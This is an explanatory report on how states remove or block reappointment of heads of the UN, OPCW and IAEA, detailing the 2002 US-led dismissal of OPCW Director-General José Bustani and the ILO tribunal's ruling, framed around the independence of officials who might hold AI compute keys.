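# Removal and Blocked Reappointment of International Agency Heads by Powerful States, and What It Means for AI Compute Keys

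## How are the heads of international agencies appointed, and what is meant to protect them?

Some proposals for governing artificial intelligence would give international officials a compute key, a secret cryptographic key whose signature AI chips need to run a very large computation. This would do little good if a government that disliked an official's decisions could have the official replaced. It therefore matters how easily a powerful state can get rid of the head of an international organization.

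Between 1996 and 2005 the United States tried three times to end the tenure of an agency head, the chief official of an international organization. In 1996 it denied Boutros Boutros-Ghali a second term as Secretary-General of the United Nations. In 2002 it obtained the dismissal of José Bustani, Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the body in The Hague that implements the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention. In 2005 it tried and failed to stop the reappointment of Mohamed ElBaradei at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the body in Vienna that inspects civilian nuclear programmes. All three held office under rules that cover how a head is appointed but barely cover removal.

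### Conference, board and secretariat

The OPCW and the IAEA have the same basic structure. Every member state has one vote in the conference. A smaller governing board supervises the work between conferences, with 41 states on the OPCW's Executive Council and 35 on the IAEA's Board of Governors. The agency head leads the permanent staff, called the secretariat. The UN has more organs, but when it appoints its head, the General Assembly has the role of the conference and the fifteen-member Security Council has the role of the board.

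Formally, an agency's conference ranks above its board. Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, calls the conference the "principal organ" of the OPCW. Findlay (2020) argues in *The Role of International Organizations in WMD Compliance and Enforcement* that the boards matter more politically because they make the hard decisions about states accused of cheating. Powerful states nearly always have seats on these boards. Ten of the 35 seats on the IAEA's board go to the members most advanced in nuclear technology, and 16 of the 41 on the OPCW's go, as a rule, to the states with the largest chemical industries in their regions.

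Agency heads differ in what they can decide alone. The OPCW Director-General hires the staff, organizes the secretariat and supervises the inspectors, but cannot declare a state in breach of the treaty. If the secretariat cannot resolve its doubts about a state, it must take them to the Executive Council. The IAEA's Director General has more discretion. According to Findlay, he can seek a special inspection without going to the Board first, and he prepares the case against a suspect state that the Board then judges. The UN Secretary-General may bring to the Security Council any matter that he thinks threatens international peace.

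These officials can hire, investigate and raise the alarm, while member states keep the power to punish. Governments still have reason to care who holds the post. Findlay notes that an OPCW Director-General decided to set up the mission that investigated chemical attacks in Syria, and a more timid one might not have. A keyholder would have a power that none of these three heads has, which is to stop a state from doing something merely by withholding a signature.

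### Who appoints, and by what majority

Article 97 of the UN Charter, in *Chapter XV*, sets the basic rule for appointing the Secretary-General. The equivalent rules are Article VIII, paragraph 43 of the Chemical Weapons Convention for the head of the OPCW and Article VII of the IAEA Statute for the head of the IAEA. The IAEA's *Rules and Procedures of the Board of Governors* add rules on voting. In the table, "present and voting" means that abstentions and absences do not count.

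| | UN | OPCW | IAEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step | Security Council recommends | Executive Council recommends | Board of Governors appoints |
| Majority needed | 9 of 15, with no permanent member against | Two-thirds of all members: 28 of 41 | Two-thirds of those present and voting: 24 if all 35 vote |
| Second step | General Assembly appoints | Conference appoints | General Conference approves |
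| Majority needed | Simple majority of those present and voting | Consensus if possible, otherwise two-thirds of those present and voting | Simple majority of those present and voting |
| Term | Five years by Assembly resolution; none in the Charter | Four years, renewable once | Four years, no limit on renewals |
| Rule on removal | None | None | None specific to the head |

The first step, the Security Council's recommendation, matters most because the General Assembly normally receives only one name. The Assembly asked for this practice in 1946, in the resolution that also set the first Secretary-General's term and the simple majority rule. The United Nations' *Article 97*, its own record of how it has applied the article, shows the Security Council following the practice in its first two appointments. Since each of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom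 and the United States) can veto a name, the real contest is among them. The Global Observatory's *Avoiding Deadlock in the Selection of a New UN Secretary-General* (2026) describes the deadlock of 1981, when Kurt Waldheim sought a third term. China repeatedly vetoed him because it wanted someone from a developing country, while the United States repeatedly vetoed the Tanzanian candidate, Salim Ahmed Salim. Javier Pérez de Cuéllar emerged as a compromise after sixteen rounds of voting over six weeks. The Council has since used informal "straw votes" to find out who is acceptable before anyone casts a formal veto. *Issues emerging with respect to the 2026 appointment of the next Secretary-General* (Sievers and Daws, 2025) notes that Article 97 of the UN Charter is still the basis for choosing the tenth Secretary-General in 2026.

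No state has a veto at the OPCW or the IAEA, but the two boards count votes differently. A candidate in the OPCW's Executive Council needs the votes of two-thirds of all members, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. The IAEA's Board does not count abstentions. When ElBaradei's second term was ending, IAEA (2005) described the requirement loosely as two-thirds of the vote of the 35-member Board, and added that if no candidate reached it, the process would start again with a new slate. The General Conference then votes on whether to approve the appointment. In 2023, for instance, it approved Rafael Grossi's new term at the first plenary meeting of its annual session (IAEA, *Approval of the Appointment of the Director General*, 2023).

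How long a head can serve also differs. An OPCW head can serve at most eight years, a limit its conference restated in *Renewal of the Appointment of the Director-General* (2021). At the IAEA, Sigvard Eklund served for twenty years and Hans Blix for sixteen, but an IAEA head who wants to stay that long has no guarantee of doing so and must win the votes of two-thirds of the Board again every four years.

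### The promises of independence

All three founding texts protect agency heads mainly through a pair of promises, made in nearly the same words. Under Article 100 of the UN Charter, the oldest version, the Secretary-General and the staff may not seek or receive instructions from any government or other outside authority. Each member state undertakes to respect the international character of their work and "not to seek to influence them in the discharge of their responsibilities". Paragraphs 46 and 47 of the Convention's Article VIII repeat both promises for the OPCW, and Article VII.F of the Statute does so for the IAEA. The UN also made the officials' promise into an oath, which Trygve Lie, the first Secretary-General, swore before the Assembly.

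Two things about these promises limit what they can do for an agency head in trouble.

These protections guard against governments acting singly but do almost nothing to restrain governments acting together. Under the Convention, OPCW officials are responsible "only to the Conference and the Executive Council", and both bodies consist of states. The IAEA Statute goes further and puts the Director General under the authority and control of the Board. A minister who telephones an agency head with an order is plainly breaking the state's promise. It is much less clear that the minister breaks it by spending a month collecting votes against the agency head in the board, because member states sit on the board to vote.

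The clauses also set no penalty and name no one to whom an official under pressure can complain. The OPCW's conference has a general power to remedy situations that contravene the Convention, but it is made up of the states that would be applying the pressure. Members can also withhold money. Each owes an assessed contribution, a fixed share of the budget, and loses its vote only once its arrears equal two full years of dues. A large contributor could therefore stop paying and keep voting against the Director-General until it reached that limit.

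The fixed term is the other protection, although none of the texts describes it as one. That interpretation comes from the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, a court that hears employment disputes for many international organizations. In *Judgment No. 2232*, its 2003 ruling on Bustani's dismissal, the tribunal wrote that appointment for a limited term is among the things that protect the independence of agency heads. The idea is that someone who is sure of the post until a known date can risk displeasing people until then, which is true only if nobody can end the term early.

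### What the texts leave out

The Convention has no provision for ending the Director-General's term early. Article VIII lists eleven tasks for the conference, including appointing the Director-General, but neither the list nor the rest of the article mentions dismissing one. The drafters had considered expulsion more generally, since paragraph 2 bars the organization from depriving a state of its membership. The conference could have filled the gap in the OPCW's *Terms of Appointment of the Director-General* (1997), a decision on what Bustani's contract should contain. The decision covered salary, allowances, housing, staff benefits and a mechanism to keep all of this in line with what other agency heads received, but it included no terms for ending the appointment early.

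This kind of silence can be read in two opposite ways, and both sides used it in Bustani's case. Bustani argued that a body with the power to appoint and renew has only those powers, and that the drafters cannot have meant a Director-General to be removable mid-term except for a crime or something close to one. The OPCW answered that the Convention did provide grounds for removal and that its conference was competent to act. The organization's best textual support is probably paragraph 19, which lets the conference take decisions on any matter within the scope of the Convention, including the powers and functions of the secretariat. That power is broad, but lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether it is broad enough to override a four-year appointment.

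The UN Charter is even less specific. Its articles on the Secretariat contain neither a removal rule nor a length of term. The UN's early record of practice under Article 97 has headings for the normal term, continuation in office and resignation, but none for dismissal.

The rules on removal are less clear at the IAEA. The Statute has no rule on dismissing the Director General, but it does allow staff to be dismissed under regulations that the Board makes. It is unclear whether the Director General counts as staff, because one paragraph of Article VII makes him the head of the staff and another mentions "the Director General and the staff" as if they were separate. Since the Board also has explicit control over him, it would have a stronger basis for claiming a power of removal than the OPCW's conference did.

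On this reading, the Board would need fewer votes to dismiss a Director General than to appoint one. Its rules list the decisions that require a two-thirds majority, and all others need only a simple majority. The list includes appointing a Director General but not dismissing one. If all 35 governors voted, an appointment would take 24 votes and a dismissal 18. The Board could decide, also by simple majority, to require two-thirds for a dismissal, but that possibility may be too uncertain to protect an official with a controversial job.

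### Three ways to lose the post

Removal here means ending an agency head's appointment before the term expires. Blocked reappointment means preventing a head who seeks another term from getting one. The two can look the same from outside, since in both cases a government wanted the head gone and the head left, but they require very different numbers of votes.

A state that wants to remove a head before the term ends has to assemble a majority, and if the vote fails the head stays. A head seeking reappointment needs a new majority and must leave at the end of the term without one, so opponents need only a blocking minority, the smallest number of votes that can stop a decision. At the UN, one permanent member is enough. At the IAEA it takes 12 governors if all 35 vote, and at the OPCW it takes 14 Council members who vote against or abstain. No organ has to find that the head did anything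 wrong, and it is hard to argue that anyone has broken a contract that ran its full term.

Whether an agency head is vulnerable to removal, blocked reappointment or both depends on the renewal rules and how far into their tenure they are. An OPCW Director-General in a second term cannot be reappointed, so the only threat is removal. An IAEA head who wants to stay on can be blocked at every renewal.

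The diplomats who wrote the Charter may have foreseen that a veto could block a Secretary-General's reappointment. In 1950 Lie's five-year term was running out, the Soviet Union opposed him, and the Security Council could not agree on a recommendation. The General Assembly kept him in office for three more years anyway, by 46 votes to 5 with 8 abstentions. One argument for the extension was that the founding conference in San Francisco had deliberately left the length of the term out of the Charter to prevent such a veto. The United States spoke in favour of the extension. The Soviet Union and its allies replied that an extension is a reappointment and so needs the Council's recommendation, and some delegations announced that their governments would not recognize Lie as Secretary-General.

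Lie resigned in 1952, before the extra three years were up. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the boycott drove him out. Resignation under pressure is the hardest of the three exits to identify because it needs no vote or stated reason. It may also leave no decision for a court to annul. For a government, it is the easiest exit to seek and the natural one to ask for first. In March 2002 the United States put a motion to the OPCW's Executive Council inviting Bustani to resign by the end of the month. The motion failed and he stayed, but in April the conference terminated his appointment. In its defence, the OPCW later argued that the Council had considered only an invitation to resign and that the conference had decided a different question.

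## How was José Bustani removed from the chemical weapons agency in 2002?

Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became the OPCW's first Director-General in 1997. In May 2000, a year before his first term ended, the member states reappointed him by acclamation, without a vote, for a term running until 2005. By his own account, the United States suggested the early reappointment. In May 2001 the American representative publicly thanked him for his "tireless work". Eight months later the United States asked Brazil to recall him.

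### The approach to Brazil and the demand that he resign

In letters to foreign ministers, Bustani wrote that American diplomats had asked the Brazilian government in January 2002 to call him home as if he were its employee. He had the secretariat circulate the letters, in the OPCW's *Information Relevant to Item 3 of the Provisional Agenda* (2002), before the vote. *Chemical Weapons Convention Chief Removed at U.S. Initiative* (Brugger, 2002) cites a US official who gave much the same account and added that Germany, Japan, Poland and South Korea had joined in this quiet diplomacy.

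Brazil refused to recall Bustani. He was on leave from its foreign service, so Washington may have thought that a discreet request would work. The head of the Brazilian delegation, Araujo Castro (2002), explained in *Statement by Ambassador Luiz Augusto de Araujo Castro* that his government would not instruct Bustani to resign, because a Director-General answers to the whole membership. Bustani argued that the request broke the member states' promise to respect the international character of his post. He had a good case, because governments were privately asking another to order an international official home, which is very close to what the drafters of that promise wanted to rule out.

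The pressure then moved to The Hague, where on 18 February the deputy American representative met separately with two members of Bustani's office. The deputy told each of them that Bustani should leave within 30 days if he wanted to avoid damage to his reputation, and that otherwise the Executive Council's March session would probably suffer. On 21 February Bustani wrote to Colin Powell, the Secretary of State. He offered to come to Washington, and said he could not slip away because one or a few members asked, since all of them had elected him. According to Bustani, the United States first approached him directly on 28 February and said he should resign. On 1 March it began lobbying the governments of all the Council's members.

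### The American charges and Bustani's replies

Washington set out its complaints in a paper sent to governments in early March. Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Diplomatic Offensive Removes OPCW Director-General* (2002), the fullest account from the time, counted 30 of them. The American representative, Donald Mahley, made the case again when the conference met in April. Bustani answered the charges one by one in a long annex to his letters.

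The most frequent complaint was about money. The Americans said Bustani had overspent in 2000, asked for budgets that members would never approve, and left the Council without the clear figures it needed to deal with the crisis that followed. As a result, the OPCW was carrying out little more than half of its planned inspections. Bustani blamed the way the budget worked. Countries that possess chemical weapons must repay the OPCW for inspecting the destruction of those weapons, and the budget counts the repayments as income in advance. In 2000 one country's destruction work fell behind schedule, so the expected money never came. He said the conference had accepted this explanation in 2001. He added that the United States had imposed an inadequate budget for 2001 and still owed 1.6 million euros, and that the OPCW's chief financial officers had all been Americans nominated by Washington.

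Mahley (2002), in *Statement for Special Conference of States Parties*, put more weight on Bustani's conduct. He accused Bustani of disdain for the Council, arbitrary decisions about staff and a refusal to consult. He said problems in the secretariat had come up at almost every one of the Council's 28 meetings, so Bustani could hardly claim to be surprised. Bustani answered that the Council was deadlocked by its members' quarrels over money. At one session it had taken five decisions and put off 27.

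The March paper also accused him of threatening punitive inspections of chemical plants in five countries after those countries complained to him about finances and verification. Bustani said this was impossible because an inspection plan needs four signatures, including those of his deputy and the director of verification. He acknowledged squeezing 25 industry inspections into two months in early 2001, but said the only change to the existing plan was a cut in the number of inspections in the United States.

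The US official who spoke to Brugger said the last straw was Bustani's attempt to get rid of his Australian deputy, John Gee. Bustani's annex addresses a related complaint, that he had sidelined Gee, and lists the committees Gee chaired and the documents that needed his signature. It does not mention an attempt to remove Gee.

Washington also complained that Bustani had taken on roles nobody had given him. He had offered OPCW inspectors for the UN's work in Iraq over the objections of member states, and after the 11 September 2001 attacks he had offered the agency's help against chemical terrorism. He defended the Iraq offer by saying that a UN Security Council resolution had called on Iraq to join the Convention and that the conference had told him to seek universal membership. On terrorism, he pointed out that the Convention already obliges the OPCW to help a member attacked with chemical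 weapons, whoever the attacker is.

A US official told CBS News, in *Chem Weapons Regulator Out*, that Bustani's lapses were "not legal crimes" and might look petty individually, but that together they had caused the organization to decline. Douglas Scott, president of a Canadian group that studied disarmament treaties, reviewed the American list of complaints for delegates. He argued that corruption, defying the member states' directions or exceeding his legal powers could justify dismissal, but that the list contained no such charge. He also attributed about a quarter of the complaints to the shortage of funds, for which he largely blamed the United States. Bustani had offered to let an independent body investigate him, but the Americans had told the Council they would not accept the offer.

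### The motion fails in the Council

John Bolton, the US under secretary of state for arms control, flew to The Hague on the eve of the Executive Council's meeting of 19 to 22 March and asked Bustani in person to resign. The Associated Press reported this in 2005, when Bolton was seeking confirmation as ambassador to the UN, in a story carried by the Sun Journal that cited American and OPCW officials. Bob Rigg, a former aide to Bustani, recalled that Bolton said something like "Now we'll do it the other way" and walked out.

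By then Bustani had an opinion from the OPCW's Legal Adviser, later circulated in the *Note by the Director-General Forwarding the Legal Adviser's Opinion* (2002). The adviser concluded that Bustani could not be dismissed mid-term because the Convention had no provision for removal, and added that the members' chance to replace him had come in 2000, when they could have declined to renew him. The adviser worked for Bustani, which gave governments a reason to discount the opinion.

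The motion of no confidence received 17 votes, 11 short of the 28 it needed. Brazil, China, Cuba, Iran and Russia voted against it, 18 members abstained and one was absent. Disarmament Diplomacy wrongly reported that the Council had passed it. The State Department still argued that the vote proved Bustani could no longer lead and should resign. Bustani pointed out that 24 of the 41 members had not supported the motion.

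On the day of that vote, the United States asked for a special session of the conference, the first in the OPCW's history. Because the Council had not agreed to call one, the request needed the support of a third of all member states, which it had by 9 April. The conference can appoint a Director-General only on the Council's recommendation, but it would now consider dismissing one without a recommendation, after the Council had failed to back a milder motion.

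### The special session and the disputed offer

The secretariat circulated the American explanatory papers and draft decision on Friday 19 April, and the session opened two days later. Twenty-five states, most of them European, sponsored the OPCW's *Draft Decision Under Item Three of the Provisional Agenda* (2002). It ends Bustani's appointment with immediate effect, and the only reason it gives is "lack of confidence". It cites paragraph 19 of Article VIII, the conference's general power of decision, as its authority.

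In his *Statement by the Director-General at the Special Session* (OPCW, 2002), Bustani told delegates that he had refused to resign so that every member, however small, would have to take a public position. If they dismissed him, he said, any Director-General could lose the post because one state disliked his "management style". In reply, Mahley read out parts of a document dated 5 April that he said only the United States had received. According to these passages, Bustani wanted to explore ways of making the session unnecessary and was prepared to replace Gee with an American "freely chosen by the United States". Washington had turned this down. Mahley asked how this offer fitted with Bustani's talk of independence and with the Convention's rule that competence must come first in hiring.

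Bustani took the floor, called the statement slanderous and invited Mahley to submit the document. Mahley said he would, along with a related press article. The next day Bustani put a written denial on record, also titled *Statement by the Director-General at the Special Session* (2002). He wrote that neither he nor his personal staff had known of any such document and that, if it existed, nobody in the secretariat had prepared it. The same day, the secretariat circulated, for the United States, an *Excerpt from the "Correio Braziliense"* (2002), a Brazilian newspaper article dated 8 April.

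The charge is unproven, because a newspaper article published three days later cannot show who wrote the offer. The passages Mahley quoted refer to Bustani in the third person, so somebody else may have drafted them, with or without his approval, and Bustani's denial does not cover people outside the secretariat. If the charge is true, it is damaging, because Bustani would have been offering a powerful member a senior post in return for keeping his own. Mahley overstated the charge when he said that Bustani meant to depose Gee arbitrarily. According to the passage Mahley had just read, Gee's term was about to end anyway.

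The rules required a 24-hour wait in case members could reach consensus, according to an OPCW press release (2002). OPCW officials told CBS News that several delegations booed during the wait because the Americans had not produced a promised document explaining their allegations. The ambassadors of Algeria, France and Sri Lanka calculated that dismissing Bustani would cost the organization 217,335 euros. The conference then voted by roll call on 22 April.

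### How abstentions decided the vote

Forty-eight states voted to dismiss Bustani, seven voted against and 43 abstained, according to the official roll call in the OPCW's *Report of the First Special Session* (2002). Gabon and Ukraine were absent. The votes against came from Belarus, Brazil, China, Cuba, Iran, Mexico and Russia. Early reports, including the one in Disarmament Diplomacy, list only six votes against because they leave out Belarus.

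Abstentions do not count towards the conference's two-thirds majority, so the motion needed 37 of the 55 votes cast for or against. The table shows what the results in both bodies would have been under other counting rules.

| Body and votes counted | Total counted | Two-thirds | Votes for | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council, all members (actual rule) | 41 | 28 | 17 | Fails by 11 |
| Council, present and voting | 22 | 15 | 17 | Passes |
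| Conference, present and voting (actual rule) | 55 | 37 | 48 | Passes with 11 to spare |
| Conference, abstentions included | 98 | 66 | 48 | Fails by 18 |
| Conference, all members | 145 | 97 | 48 | Fails by 49 |

The United States lost the March vote with the support of 41% of the Council's members, then won the April vote with the support of 33% of the conference's members. It would have won in March under the conference's rule and lost badly in April under the Council's. Abstentions had the same effect as votes against removal in the Council, but the conference left them out of the count, which helped the United States.

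Bustani warned states without a seat on the Council, in a letter of 2 April, that abstaining at the conference would favour the motion and that governments opposed to his dismissal would have to vote against it. A week later his own assistant, Gordon Vachon, still misunderstood the rule, telling reporters that the Americans needed two-thirds of the entire membership. Araujo Castro repeated Bustani's warning to the whole conference on the opening day. By the time of the vote, most of the 43 abstaining states must have known what abstaining would do. It let them avoid offending the United States without putting their names to the dismissal.

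With 48 votes in favour of removing him, Bustani needed 25 against to keep his post, so 18 of the 43 abstainers would have had to vote no. The abstainers included Argentina, France, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa. The conference still leaves abstentions out when it calculates the majority. The Trench's *Sanctioning Syria* shows that it did so at its twenty-fifth regular session, when members voted on sanctions against Syria by 87 to 15 with 34 abstentions.

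Unpaid dues also kept some states from voting. According to the OPCW's *States Parties in Arrears in the Payment of Their Financial Contributions* (2002), 30 countries had reached the two-year limit on arrears by the day of the vote, and 12 of them had come to The Hague. The 12 included Moldova, a sponsor of the motion, and Nicaragua, which could have recovered its vote by paying 88 euros. The United States owed far more than any of them but was within the limit, which is based on each country's own dues.

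Gee, the deputy whom Bustani had allegedly tried to remove, ran the agency until the members found a successor. They planned to find one by 10 June, but the Council did not have enough suitable candidates and appealed for more, particularly from developing countries. It chose Rogelio Pfirter, an Argentine diplomat, on 16 July, and the conference appointed him by acclamation on 25 July. Bustani took his case to the ILO tribunal, which ruled a year later that the dismissal was unlawful.

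### The threat to withhold dues

The United States paid 22% of the OPCW's budget. In his letter of 2 April, Bustani wrote that Washington was threatening not to pay unless he left. An OPCW official described the threats to Brugger as implicit, and CBS News reported on the day of the vote that Washington had threatened to cut funding, which might force the agency to close. Mahley made no such threat in his speech. The evidence for the threats comes mostly from Bustani and OPCW officials, though their accounts agree.

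Bustani told the conference that the American share that year was 12 million euros and that Washington had already paid half, so it could withhold only six million, or about 11% of the year's contributions. He considered that a small price for the organization's independence, and said that even if other countries also withheld money, the gap would be 10 or 12 million. He was probably too optimistic. Members could have covered one year's shortfall, but permanently losing the full American share of 22% would have been much harder to cover, and six countries, including the United States, Japan and Britain, paid 70% of the budget.

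Governments that voted to dismiss Bustani cited a loss of confidence in him. Britain's reasons are the best documented, because they were questioned in Parliament. Shortly before the special session, Baroness Symons, a minister, blamed the OPCW's troubles on structural problems, late payments by members and "a degree of mismanagement" (Hansard's *Chemical Weapons* (2002), the official record of the debate). Two days after the vote, another minister, Ben Bradshaw, wrote that Britain had wanted to keep the Convention viable in the long term, and that Bustani had lost the confidence of a significant number of Council members (Hansard (2002)). This is partly circular, since Britain was one of the 17 that had voted no confidence in March. When a member of his own party asked what Bustani had actually done, Bradshaw said he would rather not go into details. Concern for the Convention's viability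 could easily have included fear of losing American money, but he did not say so.

India and every European Union state except France voted for dismissal. In 2013 Bustani, still bitter about India's vote, told Shobhan Saxena of *The Hindu* that he had counted on India's support to bring other developing countries to his side. He blamed American pressure for India's decision. Among the opponents, Russia objected that the Convention does not provide for early removal, and Iran called the result a blow to multilateralism.

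Brazilian newspapers alleged that the United States had offered to pay other countries' arrears in return for their votes. A State Department official denied it, though several states reportedly settled their debts in the last days before the vote. Moldova's case counts against the allegation, because it had put its name to the motion and needed about 94,000 euros to recover its vote, but nobody paid.

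On 15 May, 23 days after the dismissal, the OPCW announced that the United States had paid its contribution for the year in full. The timing fits the reported threat, although Washington had paid the first half while Bustani was still in office and might have paid the rest anyway. The United States also gave an extra $2 million for activities that it approved. Bustani had told the conference that his departure would not bring in large sums, and that the agency would shrink in 2003 whoever ran it. By October the OPCW was planning to leave 33 posts vacant the next year, 22 of them in inspection and verification.

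### Why Washington wanted him out

The best-known explanation for Bustani's removal concerns Iraq. If Iraq had joined the Convention, it would have had to declare its chemical weapons and admit OPCW inspectors, which might have weakened the American argument for war. The idea was circulating before the vote, and a member of the House of Lords put it to Baroness Symons, who rejected it as conjecture. In its March paper, Washington objected to Bustani's role in Iraq, so Iraq was certainly one of its grievances. But a State Department official dismissed as silly the suggestion that the United States was clearing a path to invasion.

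The claim that Iraq was decisive depends on later interviews. The strongest witness is Avis Bohlen, a career diplomat who had been one of Bolton's top deputies and had no obvious reason to make the American side look worse. She told the Associated Press in 2005 that Bustani's initiative on Iraq "made Bolton decide he had to go". Heinrich Reimann, the Swiss diplomat who chaired the special session, thought only that the theory could be true.

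Bustani himself made the strongest claim, telling Saxena that his inspectors had planned to visit Iraq in January 2002 and that an inspection would have made the invasion impossible. Iraq had destroyed its chemical weapons years earlier, so inspectors would have found none. But his conclusion does not follow, because UN inspectors returned in November 2002 and found no stockpiles, and the United States still invaded four months later. His memory may also have changed over time. He said in 2013 that he had known by December 2001 that the Americans were serious about getting rid of him, but in February 2002 he wrote to Powell that he had learned of their complaints only in the previous few days.

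Most of the contemporary evidence of a quarrel over inspections in the United States comes from Bustani. He told the conference that he insisted on the same access for inspectors everywhere, and that one member state, which he did not name, had once tried to make him hand over copies of every inspection report. Later in 2002, after his dismissal, he said that Bolton had telephoned him in June 2001 in a menacing tone, and had wanted him to overlook some American inspection results and hire certain Americans. Bolton declined to comment when the Associated Press asked him about the affair in 2005. The American complaint about punitive inspections at least confirms that the two sides were arguing about inspections.

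The evidence for Bolton's part in the campaign also comes largely from the 2005 interviews. Bohlen said that he was "very much in charge", but she and Ralph Earle, a veteran arms negotiator, agreed that the idea of removing Bustani had not been Bolton's. Earle said officials in the bureau were already unhappy with Bustani's management and with what they saw as his ego. These accounts make it hard to explain the removal as Bolton's personal vendetta.

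The GAO's *Chemical Weapons* (2002), published in October 2002 by the auditors of the US Congress, found real weaknesses relevant to the charge of mismanagement. From 1997 to 2001 the OPCW's budgets assumed about $23.5 million in repayments for inspections, but the secretariat billed only $15.1 million. It also underestimated its staff costs. It ran a deficit of $2.8 million in 2000 and completed 200 of the 293 inspections planned for 2001. Its external auditor and its financial advisory body had been asking for more realistic budgets since 1998, and the secretariat had not fully acted on their advice. Bustani's claim that auditors had found no mismanagement was therefore true only in the sense that they had not found money missing. He also told the conference that the audit of the 2001 accounts had found no problems, but the auditor did not submit that report until 24 May, so delegates could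 not check his claim.

The GAO's findings do not put all the blame on Bustani. Member states with chemical weapons owed more than $2 million for inspections, including $1.4 million owed by the United States. The auditors could not examine how he had managed his staff, because OPCW and State Department officials limited their access when they visited The Hague in May 2002. At the time, Trevor Findlay, who ran a verification research centre in London, called the American campaign ham-fisted but also said that the agency's management and openness left "a lot to be desired".

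Bad budgeting does not explain the timing, however. The faulty forecasts went back to 1997, and the auditors had already criticized them when the United States backed Bustani's reappointment in 2000. After that, inspections fell sharply in 2001, he allegedly tried to remove Gee, and he pressed on with Iraq. The official who spoke to Brugger in 2002 named Gee as the last straw, while in 2005 Bohlen named Iraq. Her account is probably closer to the truth, because she had retired by then, whereas an official defending the dismissal in 2002 had good reason to play down Iraq.

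## What did the ILO tribunal decide, and what could its ruling not undo?

On 19 July 2002, three days after the Executive Council chose his successor, Bustani filed a complaint against the OPCW with the ILO tribunal. He asked it to annul the conference's decision and award him his pay for the three years left in his term, but he did not ask for his job back. He also asked for one million euros for "enormous pain, anguish and suffering", which he promised to give to the OPCW's programme of technical assistance for developing countries.

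In Judgment No. 2232, delivered on 16 July 2003, the Administrative Tribunal ruled that the dismissal was unlawful. Three judges decided the case on written arguments alone because neither side had asked for a hearing. Most of their legal reasoning is about whether the Tribunal had jurisdiction, since the OPCW's first defence was that it did not.

### Was the Director-General a member of staff?

In July 1997 Bustani, as the new Director-General, had sent the letter in which the OPCW accepted the tribunal's jurisdiction over complaints about its staff's terms of appointment. The OPCW now argued that the Director-General was not a member of staff. Its regulations place staff under the Director-General's authority, and its staff rules apply to people the Director-General has appointed, but neither description fitted Bustani.

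The judges began with their own statute, which refers to "officials". They had no doubt that the Director-General, as head of the secretariat, was the OPCW's foremost official. The OPCW's agreement with the Netherlands, its host country, also counted the Director-General among the organisation's officials. The judges acknowledged that this agreement did not affect their jurisdiction, but it showed how the OPCW itself used the word.

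The judges also concluded that Bustani was a "staff member", an international civil servant like the people who worked for him. They noted that he received benefits under the same regulations as other senior staff, and they quoted Article VIII, paragraph 46 of the Convention, which forbids "the Director-General, the inspectors and the other members of the staff" to take instructions from governments. The word "other" strongly supports their argument because it implies that the Director-General is a member of the staff. A dismissed head of the IAEA would find this harder to argue, because the IAEA Statute is unclear on the point.

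The OPCW also argued that the tribunal could hear a Director-General's case only if a clause expressly allowed it. UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, had noticed this gap in 1999 and added such a clause to its own Director-General's contract, but Bustani's contract had none. The OPCW cited judgments from 1984 and 1989 in which the tribunal had said that it has only the powers conferred on it, and that the parties must expressly agree to bring it a case outside its normal jurisdiction. The judges replied that UNESCO had sensibly removed a possible difficulty, but that a contract without the clause did not necessarily shut them out. They regarded Bustani's complaint as a dispute between an organization and an employee over the length of his appointment, which was already within their normal jurisdiction.

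### Was the vote a political act?

The OPCW's most far-reaching objection was that the dismissal was a political decision. The tribunal hears appeals against "administrative decisions", and the dismissal came from the conference, the OPCW's highest body. The OPCW relied on a 1973 ruling in which the tribunal refused to review a resolution of the International Telecommunication Union's governing conference.

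The judges rejected this argument in a few lines. They held that a decision to end an international civil servant's appointment early is administrative "even if it is based on political considerations", whatever the rank of the body that takes it. They called the 1973 ruling "clearly not applicable" without saying exactly why, probably because the telecommunication union's conference had adopted a general resolution, whereas the OPCW's conference had ended one man's contract. The judges wrote in the same passage that all individual decisions alleged to breach a contract must be open to review.

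If the judges had accepted the objection, almost no agency head dismissed by a vote of member states could have challenged the dismissal before them, because such votes nearly always have political reasons.

The OPCW's last objection concerned the internal appeal. Its staff rules require employees to go to an in-house Appeals Council before going to the tribunal. Bustani would have had to appeal against a decision of the conference to a body set up under his own former authority, then wait for a final decision from the new Director-General. Both sides agreed that this made no sense. The OPCW argued that this showed the rules were never meant for a Director-General. The judges held that unsuitable rules could not deny an international civil servant access to a court.

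The judges added that the staff rules allowed a direct appeal anyway. This is the weakest step in their reasoning, because the rule they quoted in a footnote lets an employee skip the Appeals Council "in agreement with the Director-General", and they did not mention any such agreement. Their broader point does not depend on that rule, though. The OPCW had suggested that Bustani could have tried negotiation, mediation or arbitration, but all of these would have needed the OPCW's cooperation.

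### Why "lack of confidence" was not enough

Bustani argued that the OPCW had called the special session improperly and that the conference had no power to dismiss him. He also said that it had given no adequate reasons, broken his contract and misused its authority by giving in to an American threat to withhold money.

The judges rejected his argument about the session, finding that it was procedurally correct. He did not really win the argument about the conference's power either, because they accepted that it has the competence to examine any problem within the scope of the Convention and did not treat the Convention's silence about dismissal as a complete ban.

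Bustani did better on the reasons for his dismissal. The conference's decision mentioned only a "lack of confidence" in him. The OPCW argued that this was an exceptional circumstance that put the whole organization in danger. It told the tribunal that some members already had reservations about his management style in 2000, and had accepted his reappointment only because there was no other candidate and they hoped he would improve. The judges pointed out that these reservations had not prevented his reappointment by acclamation. Bustani added that a year would have been enough to find someone else, since the OPCW had replaced him within months. The judges were willing to assume that the majority had meant to endorse the American criticisms, but the decision did not adopt any of them, and the judges called its reasons "extremely vague".

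The judges also set out a principle that would have defeated the dismissal even if the decision had listed every American complaint. They wrote that the independence of international civil servants protects both the officials and the proper working of their organizations. Agency heads get part of this protection from their fixed terms. The judges considered that letting the appointing body end those terms in its "unfettered discretion" would be an unacceptable violation of the principles on which international organizations rest, because it would leave officials vulnerable to pressure and to political change. They cited the two promises of independence in Article VIII of the Convention.

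The judges could not rule out one exception, that early dismissal might be justified in cases of grave misconduct. Because such a dismissal is a punishment, the official must first be able to mount an effective defence before an independent and impartial body. Bustani had no such opportunity. He had answered the charges in letters and speeches, but these were addressed to the governments that were about to vote on him.

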